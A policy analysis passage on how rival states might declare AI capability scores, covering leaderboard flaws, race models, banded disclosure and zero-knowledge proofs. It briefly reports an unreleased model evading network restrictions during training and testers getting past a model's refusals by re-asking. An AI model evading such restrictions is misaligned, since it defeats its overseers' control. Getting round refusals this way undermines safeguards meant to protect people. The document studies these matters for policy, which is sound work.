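Starting from GPT-5, the 5-point rule would have required reports for GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025, GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, and probably GPT-6 Astra in September, or about one every four months. The December case was very close. GPT-5.2 Pro was 5.07 points above GPT-5 and its 90 percent range was about 4 points wide, so the gain might fall below 5 when Epoch next refits the index. A treaty would need to specify which edition of the index applies and that borderline cases count.

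A state can detect a jump in scores only through its own testing, so a government that wanted to delay a report could put off the test. Scheduled reports limit how long that would work. The two methods are therefore stronger together, with a full report every six months and a notice when a new model crosses the threshold.

### Continuous access

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes closer monitoring of the companies that build leading models, so that assessments don't become stale "within days or weeks of publication". Auditors would periodically examine things that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture, while automated monitoring would track things that change quickly, such as how a model behaves for customers, and raise an alert when something changed.

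START let each side keep observers at the other's assembly plants for mobile missiles to monitor continuously what came out. New START dropped this as part of a simpler and cheaper set of checks. An AI laboratory has no equivalent exit to monitor, because it can put a new model to use on the computers that trained it.

Continuous access to a model would let a rival retest it whenever a better harness appeared, without relying on the declaring state. But the rival could also collect the model's answers to train its own model, and it would see only the system that the state chose to connect. For two hostile governments, the harm from leaked answers would probably outweigh the benefit of a fresher score. They could still allow a small automated test of a public product each month, which would at least show when a company had replaced one version with another without announcing it.

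### The burden on testers

Money is a minor obstacle for governments. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, reports that one project spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs covering 9 models and 9 benchmarks, or less than $2 a run. Skilled staff are scarcer. The sample declaration for Model K allowed 240 hours of expert work for the best-effort score. Doing that for each of the seven record-setting models would have taken a state 1,680 hours, about a year's work for one person, on a single task suite. Tests of network attacks and biology would add to that total, as would retesting old models.

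AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes the same problem, in which tests that bring out a model's full abilities are getting longer and more expensive while quick releases leave less time for them. AISI has published a tool that continues testing where the result is still uncertain and stops where the estimate is already precise. This would save computing time, but people would still have to read transcripts and improve the harness. If reports were due too often, testers would probably cut that work first, and the scores would be more recent but would understate the models' abilities by more.

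### Whether frequent reports feed rivalry

Frequent reports could also intensify competition. Suppose two states have equally good models and exchange scores every month, with new random errors each time. The apparent lead would switch between them five or six times a year by chance alone. Officials who want a larger AI budget could cite every apparent loss of the lead, much as the US Air Force used high estimates of Soviet missiles. New START's notifications mostly described movements within capped forces, whereas nearly every AI report would show a rise.

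Too little information is also dangerous. American belief in a missile gap grew out of ignorance about how few missiles the Soviet Union had. The better remedy is to make each report easier to interpret. Two governments could agree in advance on a range of expected growth and mark each new score as above, within or below it. If a state declared 10 hours in January and the agreed range for July was 19 to 42 hours, a July score of 30 hours would be as expected, although it had tripled, while a score of 100 hours would be a reason to call a meeting.

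## What public leaderboards already reveal about American and Chinese AI

Each government can see how the other country's AI performs without a declaration, because several organisations test leading models from both countries and publish rankings. Estimates published in 2026 of how far Chinese models trail American ones vary from 3 percent to nine months, partly because they use different units and partly because the rankings have flaws.

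### How the main rankings work

Arena began as a project at the University of California, Berkeley, under the name Chatbot Arena. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, describes how visitors type a request, read answers from two randomly chosen anonymous models and pick the one they prefer. Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method similar to chess ratings. On the usual chess scale, where R is a model's rating,

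chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) ÷ 400))

A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64 percent of votes, and one with a 40-point lead about 56 percent. The ratings record what visitors like, so a persuasive wrong answer can beat a correct one.

Other rankings rely on tests. The company Artificial Analysis combines results on many benchmarks into one index, as Epoch AI does. LiveBench, which researchers at the American company Abacus.AI and several universities launched in 2024, uses questions with checkable answers and regularly replaces them to limit contamination.

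Epoch AI found that only American models had led its index since 2023, and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months. In a separate comparison, it found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Most leading open-weight models are Chinese, but that comparison leaves out China's closed models.

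### What they showed in 2026

Stanford University's AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent in March, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026).

In July Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 took first place on Arena's coding ranking within hours of its launch. NDTV reported that no Chinese model had done so before. Arena requires at least 1,000 votes for a rating, so visitors probably cast most of those votes before the launch, while the model was anonymous. Kimi K3 came third on Artificial Analysis's index that month, behind two American models. By September it had fallen to ninth, The Korea Times reported in *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*, because developers had released stronger models.

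Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the American lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks". Alibaba owns his newspaper, the South China Morning Post, and made one of the two models that prompted the remark.

Bloomberg Intelligence, the financial news company's research arm, put the gap between American and Chinese AI at 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The article mentions LiveBench's ranking but does not explain how the analysts calculated the gap. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a gap of about 3 percent. China Daily is state-owned, but this figure also came from Bloomberg Intelligence. The article quotes a Tsinghua University dean who put the gap at two to three months.

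AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with earlier closed models. GLM-5.2 matched the best models from four months earlier on 70 short tasks, but on longer simulated network attacks it matched one from nearly seven months earlier. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It says it did little to elicit the open models' best performance, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

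Late in November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* projected a gap of up to nine months. It started from an estimate of three to six months that Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, published in September, and added the possible effects of tighter American chip rules and new obstacles to distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The article also reported that Claude Fable 5.2 then scored 65 on Artificial Analysis's index and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, scored 47, a gap of 28 percent. Less than two months earlier, the reported gap was 3 percent.

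### Why percent and months disagree

Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro three days later. Epoch gave them index values of 151.6 and 159.35. An analyst could describe the gap between them in any of these ways:

| Way of stating the gap | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of the leader's index value | 4.9 percent |
| The same share, if Epoch had set its whole scale 100 points lower | 13 percent |
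| Scores on an easy task suite | 96 against 98 percent |
| Scores on a hard task suite | 42 against 61 percent |
| Time since an American model first scored higher than Kimi K2.6 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 5 months |
| Time since the last American record below Kimi K2.6 (GPT-5 Pro) | 6.4 months |
| Time the leaders need to gain 7.75 points, at 14 points a year | 6.6 months |

The two task suites are invented, with difficulties of 120 and 155 and a slope of 0.1 in Epoch's formula.

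The first two rows differ because the zero point of Epoch's scale is a convention, as it is for degrees Celsius. Arena ratings have the same problem. A rating of 1,500 is 2.7 percent above one of 1,460, but adding 1,000 points to both would cut the gap to 1.6 percent with the same votes. Percentage gaps on a task suite are measured from a real zero, but they depend on how hard the suite is.

A lag measured in months is easier to interpret, but analysts still have to choose how to count the months, because companies release models in steps. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that counting from the release of the next stronger American model understates the lag, while counting from the next weaker one overstates it. He prefers to fit smooth lines to both countries' results and compare those.

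The lag in months and the gap in percentage points can change differently over time. If both countries' best models gained 15 index points in a year, the lag would stay the same, but the gap on the hard suite would shrink from 19 percentage points to 11. This may partly explain Bloomberg Intelligence's falling percentages, although LiveBench regularly replaces its questions, which should reduce the effect.

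A lag in months does not show how much the leader gained in that time. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 for about 11 of the 32 steps of the attack in The Last Ones and then stalled. Mythos Preview had finished the whole attack two months before GLM-5.2's release. AISI cautions that its estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag does not predict whether open-weight models will make the same jump.

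### How rankings can mislead

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million Arena votes on 243 models and found that some companies tested many versions of a model privately and published only the best result. Meta tested 27 in one month before releasing Llama 4.

Even if all 27 versions had been equally good, luck would have given one of them the highest rating. Arena replied that this effect is small, about 11 rating points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it disappears as new votes arrive. Under the chess rating formula, a model with an 11-point lead wins 51.6 percent of votes. Arena also rejected an estimate of more than 100 points, because it came from a simulation in which the researchers had arbitrarily chosen the spread of the ratings.

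New votes correct a rating that was high by luck, but a version of a model that flatters visitors more than the others do will keep its high rating. Arena thinks it is good that private testing helps companies find their best models, but a government trying to judge a rival's technical ability would learn little from a version chosen for its charm.

Companies can also train on the questions Arena's visitors ask. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7 percent. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0 to 70 percent, its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of questions drawn from Arena, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI model as judge, so the result may not apply to live votes. If training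 on the data helps, the ranking has favoured closed American models over open-weight Chinese ones.

Several of the researchers in this dispute worked for Cohere, a company that competes on Arena, and Arena had its reputation to protect. Arena accepted part of the criticism in its April 2026 rules. It now marks a rating as preliminary until the released model has collected enough new votes, and removes a model that differs from the version it tested before release. But companies may still test several versions of an unreleased model, see the results privately and withdraw it. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every result and suggested a limit of three private versions at a time.

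Rankings can also shift when the method changes. Artificial Analysis revised its index in the autumn of 2026, and Tom's Hardware reported that Chinese models fell slightly further behind on the added tests, including one that measures how often a model makes things up. The 18-point gap in November therefore reflects both stronger American models and a different set of tests.

### What a declaration would add

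The American government can learn much of what a Chinese declaration would contain by downloading and testing the models, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The tests are also cheap. AISI estimates that a run of 100 million tokens on a simulated network attack cost about $1.19 with V4 Pro and $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for Claude Opus 4.6. Safeguards barely interfered, as V4 Pro refused only a few tasks and AISI got past most of the refusals by asking again.

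More numbers might not change anyone's mind either. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, notes that evaluations have consistently placed Chinese models behind American ones, yet many people in Washington still believe China is catching up or winning. "Numbers are useful, but they don't drive decisions," she writes. People can also draw opposite conclusions from similar numbers. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, argued that an American lead of only six to nine months meant every month counted. The article estimates the lag at six and a half months and uses it to question whether China would overtake the US if the US slowed down.

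Qian also describes a fear that China has a secret advantage that benchmarks miss. Published rankings cannot show whether this fear is justified, because they cover only models that outsiders can test. A declaration could address it, provided the rival believed the declaration was complete.

The information missing from the rankings is mostly about American systems. Epoch dates models by their public release, but American companies often keep their best models internal for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* therefore adds two months to Epoch's average Chinese lag of seven months. At 14 index points a year, two months equals about 2.3 points, less than the uncertainty in Epoch's value for a single model. If that guess is right, declaring unreleased models would add little. But the internal model behind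 OpenAI's mathematical results suggests that the hidden lead can sometimes be much larger, and Beijing has no way to measure it.

China also has closed models, such as Alibaba's Qwen 4, which Tom's Hardware reports is available only through the company's own service. A foreign tester would therefore have to send its questions to Alibaba. If more Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models, Washington would know much less about Chinese AI than it does now and have more reason to want declarations. Neither country's military systems appear in any public ranking.

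Public leaderboards are also a poor guide to dangerous capabilities, since a popular model may be bad at network attacks. The month Kimi K3 led Arena's coding ranking, AISI and CAISI found it far behind the leading American models at exploiting software flaws, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Western institutes could run that test themselves, but Chinese testers can't test Anthropic's restricted Mythos models. A declaration would at least give Beijing an American figure to hold Washington to.

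Because of that imbalance, Washington would reveal more than it learned in a simple exchange of scores. It could ask for something else in return, such as scores for China's closed models or a count of the chips at Chinese military sites.

If Artificial Analysis misjudges a Chinese model, it corrects its index and Beijing doesn't have to explain the error. A government that signed a declaration would have to answer for a wrong score, and the public rankings would help others check its figures. Suppose Washington declared on 1 October that the best American system had an index value of 167, and an American company released a model at 175 two weeks later. Training and testing a model takes longer than that, so Beijing could ask why the declaration had left the new model out.

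## Whether disclosed scores help a rival, and ways to disclose less

If the United States declared the score of an unreleased model, China would learn something that no leaderboard shows. Chinese developers might then catch up faster, so American officials would want to know how much a score could help those developers.

A score can show a rival that something is possible. In September 2024 OpenAI published results for o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, but hid the full reasoning from users. The results still showed rivals that the approach worked. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which by DeepSeek's own figures solved 79.8 percent of a set of competition maths problems, against 79.2 percent for o1. The published scores were at most part of the reason for R1's performance, because OpenAI had also described its training method in general terms, and DeepSeek had been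 working on a similar one before o1 appeared.

A score can also give a rival a target. Chinese developers already measure themselves against the results that American companies publish. In July 2026 Alibaba claimed that a preview of its Qwen3.8 Max was second only to Claude Fable 5, NDTV reported. Only the state that is ahead faces these two disadvantages, because a leader learns nothing about what is possible from a lower score.

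Material that accompanies a score may help a rival more than the score does. Thurnherr points out that the methods testers use to bring out dangerous abilities could help others misuse existing or future models. Developers can also use released test questions to generate new training data, so ISED advises evaluators to hold back a large proportion of a test set.

Finally, a score can frighten a rival into spending more or taking fewer precautions. Economists and political scientists have studied this effect with formal models.

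### Two models of a race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled teams competing to build the first powerful AI. With two teams, the race works like this:

1. Each team has a capability *x*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow it down, so its result in the race is *x* − *s*. The higher result wins.
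3. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − *s*.
4. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and the other team's success at 1 − *h*. Here *h* is enmity, which runs from 0 (the team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (losing is as bad as a disaster).

The teams' best choices of safety level depend on what they know. If neither team knows any capability, even its own, both choose *μ* ÷ 2*h*. If each knows only its own capability, *x*, it chooses *x* ÷ (1 + *h*). If both capabilities are public, the leader chooses its lead divided by *h*. In all three cases, safety cannot exceed 1.

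Two governments that test their models but keep the results to themselves know only their own capabilities. If they exchange accurate scores, they move to the public case. The table shows what this does to the risk of disaster for three pairs of capabilities when *μ* is 2 and enmity is 1:

| Leader's capability | Follower's capability | Risk if scores stay private | Risk if scores are public |
|---|---|---|---|
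| 1.5 | 1.4 | 25% | 90% |
| 1.5 | 0.4 | 25% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 75% | 60% |

Disclosure is reassuring when the leader is far ahead, but dangerous when the two states are nearly level, because the leader sees how close its rival is and drops its precautions. Averaged over all possible pairs, the risk is 33 percent with private scores and 42 percent with public ones. With enmity of 0.5 and *μ* of 1, private scores are riskier, at 56 percent compared with 42 percent for public ones.

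In both examples, the risk falls to zero if neither team knows its own capability or the other's. Armstrong and colleagues call this effect the curse of too much information. A state considering a declaration can't return to that ignorance, because it has to test its own AI system to get a score. Their model also leaves out the benefits of testing, such as finding a fault before it does harm.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, changed one assumption. Armstrong and colleagues let the better result win for certain, whereas Emery-Xu and colleagues left room for luck. If *k* is a state's capability minus its safety, then

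chance that state 1 wins = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−m × (k₁ − k₂)))

The number *m* measures how decisive the race is. If two states are level and one cuts its safety by 0.2, that state's chance of winning rises from 50 percent to 55 percent when *m* is 1, to 77 percent when *m* is 6, and to 98 percent when *m* is 20.

In this model, public scores are more dangerous than private ones only if the race is highly decisive. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with *μ* of 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, the threshold is an *m* of about 6. When luck matters more, a leader gains little by cutting corners even if its rival is close behind. Public scores let both sides see this and quickly restore their precautions, whereas with private scores a weak state that fears it is behind keeps taking risks.

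Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that races become more decisive as they go on. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing their results. By 1942 the path to a bomb was clear, and secrecy and spending grew. It is hard to tell how decisive the AI race is. The steady rise of Epoch's index suggests that effort turns into capability quite predictably, which would make the race decisive. But AI has no obvious finishing line, so a small lead may not bring a lasting advantage.

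We can apply the formulas to the United States and China by measuring capability in months. Suppose that taking every precaution would delay a developer by eight months, and that enmity is 1. Under Armstrong and colleagues' formula, a leader that knows it is seven months ahead accepts a 12.5 percent risk of disaster, and one that knows it is four months ahead accepts 50 percent. AISI estimates that open-weight Chinese models trail by four to seven months, so the accepted risk could be anywhere between those two figures. If the precautions caused only a three-month delay, the leader would take all of them in either case. Nobody knows how long the delay would be, so we can't tell from the formulas whether exchanging scores would make this race safer.

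The models also leave out much of what a declaration might do. Each state's capability is fixed from the start, so a rival cannot learn anything useful from a score. The race happens once, and the states cannot make agreements. In an extension by Emery-Xu and colleagues, the loser's technology can also cause a disaster. This raises the risk whether scores are public or private, because each state benefits less from its own caution. The extension suits AI better than the basic model, since both countries are already running powerful systems.

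### What past disclosures did

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with historical examples. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 was public, and the Soviet Union and the United States were close in capability. President Dwight Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme low priority, but he sped it up after the launch. The first American satellite was in orbit four months after Sputnik. South Africa built its first nuclear weapon secretly in 1979 and five more by 1990, and no rival raced to match it. Where a gap is large and well known, as between most countries and the nuclear powers, the weaker state usually stays out of the race. These cases fit the model, but the researchers picked them as illustrations, and each has other explanations. For example, some of the countries that gave up nuclear weapons were under American protection.

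DeepSeek's R1 is the nearest recent parallel to Sputnik. A week after its release in January 2025, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. Trump called the model a wake-up call for American industry, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would bring some releases forward. This is direct evidence that a rival's success can speed up a competitor. But DeepSeek had published the model's parameters and an account of its training, and it charged far less than American companies. A score alone would have given competitors much less to react to.

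After Kimi K3 took first place on Arena's coding ranking in July 2026, David Sacks argued that the United States should not slow AI down with excessive regulation, according to NDTV. He already held that view, and the ranking gave him a new argument for it. Kimi K3 did not prevent a debate about slowing down. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) write in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September for a slower pace so that safety research could catch up. Altman and other industry leaders supported him, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for pacing AI.

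Training on a leader's model outputs, or spying, probably helps a follower much more than seeing the leader's scores. In early 2025 researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere trained an open-weight Chinese model on 1,000 questions with worked answers from one of Google's models. It then beat o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, on competition maths. The Chinese model was already good at maths, but a list of benchmark scores could not have improved it in that way. Spying can save even more time. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that it brought the Soviet atomic bomb forward by a year or two.

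Once a model is on sale, a rival can collect its answers, and developers usually publish its scores as well, so declaring those scores would add almost nothing. The risk is greater for an unreleased model, because a rival has neither. Even then, companies sometimes reveal more than a declaration would, as OpenAI did when it released 722 manuscripts from its internal mathematics model.

### When accurate scores calm a race

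A government may race because it overestimates its rival's strength. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that a credible Soviet disclosure during the missile gap might have prevented part of the American build-up.

Something similar could happen with AI. An official who knew only that Kimi K3 led Arena's coding ranking might have concluded that China had caught up. But British and American tests that month placed the model well behind the best American models at exploiting software flaws. NDTV quoted an AI company's technology chief as saying that the gap was collapsing and would soon disappear, but those tests are a reason to doubt him, at least on hacking.

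The argument works only when a rival's fears are exaggerated. If China underrates the models that American companies keep to themselves, an accurate American score would alarm it, as Sputnik alarmed Washington. A government can also misjudge which fears are exaggerated. In 2023 Emery-Xu and colleagues gave excitement about language models as an example of hype that might raise risk needlessly, and noted that experts thought human-level AI was decades away. Language models have since improved so fast that the example looks much weaker.

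### Bands, averages and delays

A state can reduce the cost of disclosure by declaring less. Suppose two governments agree to divide Epoch's index into five bands: below 140, the 140s, the 150s, the 160s, and 170 or more. On 1 October state A's best system has a value of 167 and state B's has 161. At 14 points a year, B is about five months behind. B knows its own value, so what it learns about A depends on the form of A's declaration:

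| What A declares | What B learns |
|---|---|
| The exact value, 167 | B is 6 points, or about five months, behind |
| The band, 160s | B may be almost a month ahead or nearly eight months behind |
| The average of A's three best systems (167, 164 and 161), which is 164 | A's best system is at least 3 points ahead |
| The value from six months earlier, 160 | B has already passed A's old value, and A is probably near 167 now |

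A ten-point band covers more than eight months of progress, so B usually can't tell whether it is close or far behind. This hides a near tie, which is the dangerous case in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but also a comfortable lead. Two-point bands would reveal almost as much as exact values, because the statistical uncertainty in a single value is several points.

Bands reveal more when a state moves from one to the next. If A reported every month, B would learn from its first report in the 160s that A had only just passed 160. If A reported every six months, its score could be anywhere from 160 to about 167. At the recent pace, A would reach the top band, which starts at 170, before the end of the year. It would then report the same band however much it improved, so the two governments would have to keep adding bands.

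For dangerous capabilities, bands based on human skill work better than bands based on points. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) sorts network-attack tasks into four levels, for technical non-experts, apprentices, practitioners and experts. Expert tasks usually require at least ten years' experience. A state could declare the highest level at which its system solves at least half the tasks, with a fifth band for systems that do not reach the lowest level. Its rival would learn what kind of attacker the system resembles without seeing any of the tasks.

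Declaring the average of A's three best models would hide how strong the best one is. If A trained a new model with a value of 179, its best value would rise by 12 points, but the average would rise by only 6, to 170. This would help A conceal a breakthrough, which is what B would most want to know about. A could also lower the average by declaring weaker models. A more useful declaration would give the best result from any developer in A without naming the company. B would then know how strong A was, while the companies in A would learn less about each other.

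### What a six-month delay costs

Suppose again that A is at 167 on 1 October but declares its April value of 160. A rival four months behind is now at about 162, so it passed 160 about two months ago. A rival seven months behind is at about 159 and will reach 160 within about a month. Either way, the rival learns only that a score it has already passed or will soon reach is possible. A six-month delay therefore removes most of the help a score could give a rival four to seven months behind.

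The rival can adjust for six months of normal progress, so the delay hides only a departure from the trend. If A reached 175 through a breakthrough in the summer, the rival would still estimate 167 and would not discover its mistake for months.

Delaying disclosure is much worse when the capability is dangerous. AISI reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had completed the simulated network attack in The Last Ones. If AISI had waited six months, other governments would have had six months less to strengthen their networks, and open-weight models might have been closer to the same ability by then.

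Delayed disclosure also makes it harder for rivals to slow down together. Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed speed. Once the best system's capability passes what safety research can handle, both firms face a growing risk of a disaster that would end their profits. If the danger is great enough, each may prefer to hold back as long as the other does. But if a firm can hide its capabilities for a while, it can race ahead before its rival notices and responds.

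Suppose safety research advances at half of a developer's top speed, and two firms have agreed to keep to that pace. A firm that secretly races for six months before the other finds out gains the equivalent of three months of full-speed work. If results became visible after one month, it would gain only two weeks' worth. Fudenberg and Koh wrote about companies, though they think their findings might apply to the United States and China. They may understate the problem because they assume a hidden capability creates no risk until the firm deploys it, whereas an unreleased OpenAI model evaded network restrictions while still in training.

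Two governments could therefore agree to delay sharing exact general scores and still report a dangerous capability immediately. This notice could be one sentence stating that a system had reached the expert level on network attacks. The rival would learn that this was possible, but also that it had to prepare.

### What Britain publishes and what it withholds

Until December 2025, the AI Security Institute (AISI) shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. It then published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which summarises two years of tests on more than 30 leading systems. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says the report is meant to cut through hype and misinformation, and that AISI also shares its findings with national security partners and foreign counterparts.

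The report limits what it discloses in several ways. It gives the best performance so far on each kind of task without naming any model or company, and it withholds details of high-risk tests. It also gives some results relative to human experts. On a private set of biology questions, for example, people with doctorates or similar experience scored 38 percent, and by 2025 the best models did about 60 percent better, which means a score of roughly 61 percent. Readers learn how models compare with experts but cannot train a model on the questions.

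Such a format still reveals a great deal. The report shows that in late 2023 the best models almost never completed software tasks that take a person at least an hour, and that by mid-2025 they did so more than 40 percent of the time. An informed reader could also guess many of the models' names, because the charts place results by release date and companies announce their releases. The report is a good template for an aggregated declaration, but it is weak evidence that a state would make one, because most of the leading models come from American companies and Britain therefore revealed little about its own strength.

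AISI has since published results for named models, including GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview. No rival is publicly known to have made a breakthrough because of these results, though such an effect would be hard to detect.

### Telling governments only

Two governments could also keep declared scores confidential, as START did with missile recordings. Published scores can move markets, give politicians an argument for haste, and reach criminals, and confidentiality avoids most of this. But in a race between states, the government that receives the scores is itself a competitor and may pass them to its own companies.

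Thurnherr suggests that an AI safety institute ask two questions before sharing information with the international network: whether it contains sensitive research or company secrets, and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or endanger national security. She would share the information if both answers are no and withhold it if either is clearly yes. Most other information needs a case-by-case decision.

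The invented Model K, which repaired 78 percent of the programs in its testers' best effort, shows how the two questions would apply between rivals. A statement that it repaired more than half of the programs reveals no research and would be of little use to a thief. Disclosing the developer's harness would reveal research and help a thief. The exact score falls in between, and whether it is safe to disclose depends on whether the model is already on sale. Thurnherr's categories assume a friendly network, so a rival government should expect to receive less than she recommends.

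### Proving that a score lies in a range

A state that declares only a band asks its rival to trust it. A zero-knowledge proof could remove some of that need. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025) gives the example of a citizen who proves that her income is under $30,000, and so qualifies for a benefit, without revealing what she earns. A state could similarly prove that its model answered at least 30 of 50 questions correctly:

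1. The state gives its rival a cryptographic fingerprint of the model.
2. The rival sends 50 questions and the correct answers.
3. The state runs the model in private. It then produces a proof that a model with that fingerprint gets at least 30 of the answers right.
4. The rival checks the proof. It learns neither the score nor the answers the model gave.

The state has to fix the model before it sees the questions. Otherwise it could train the model on them and produce a valid proof of a meaningless result. The rival also reveals its questions, so it needs new ones each time.

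South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, demonstrated proofs of this kind on real models, from handwriting recognisers to a small language model. The simplest version discloses every answer with its proof, which would let a rival train a copy of the model on the answers. Another version adds a step that calculates the accuracy and discloses only that figure. With a small change, it could disclose only that the accuracy exceeds, for example, 60 percent. The rival could still tell the general type of model from the proofs.

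Computation is the main obstacle. At zkLLM's speed of up to 15 minutes a proof, 50 one-word answers would take up to 12.5 hours, which is practical. But a model that has to answer in one word can't reason first, so it would score lower than it could.

A text-prediction test may suit these proofs better, because the model only has to process existing text. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a proof in which an auditor knows the test text, a fingerprint of the parameters and a claimed value, and learns only that the hidden parameters produce that value. The value is close to the measure that OpenAI's chief scientist proposed for comparing developers. But the auditor must also know the model's architecture, which a rival might find more useful than the score.

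Even a flawless proof has the same limits as a witnessed test. The rival can rely only on the lower end of a proven band, because the state might have weakened the model before taking the fingerprint or kept back a better one. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) examines another weakness of cryptographic certificates for private models, which is that their assumptions may not hold in real use.

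Two governments could get much of the same benefit with less mathematics. The sealed computer that tests a hidden model on hidden questions could report a band instead of a score, which would reveal less than 3 bits of information. A joint team could also watch a test and publish only the band, but its members would know the exact score, and their governments would presumably ask them for it.
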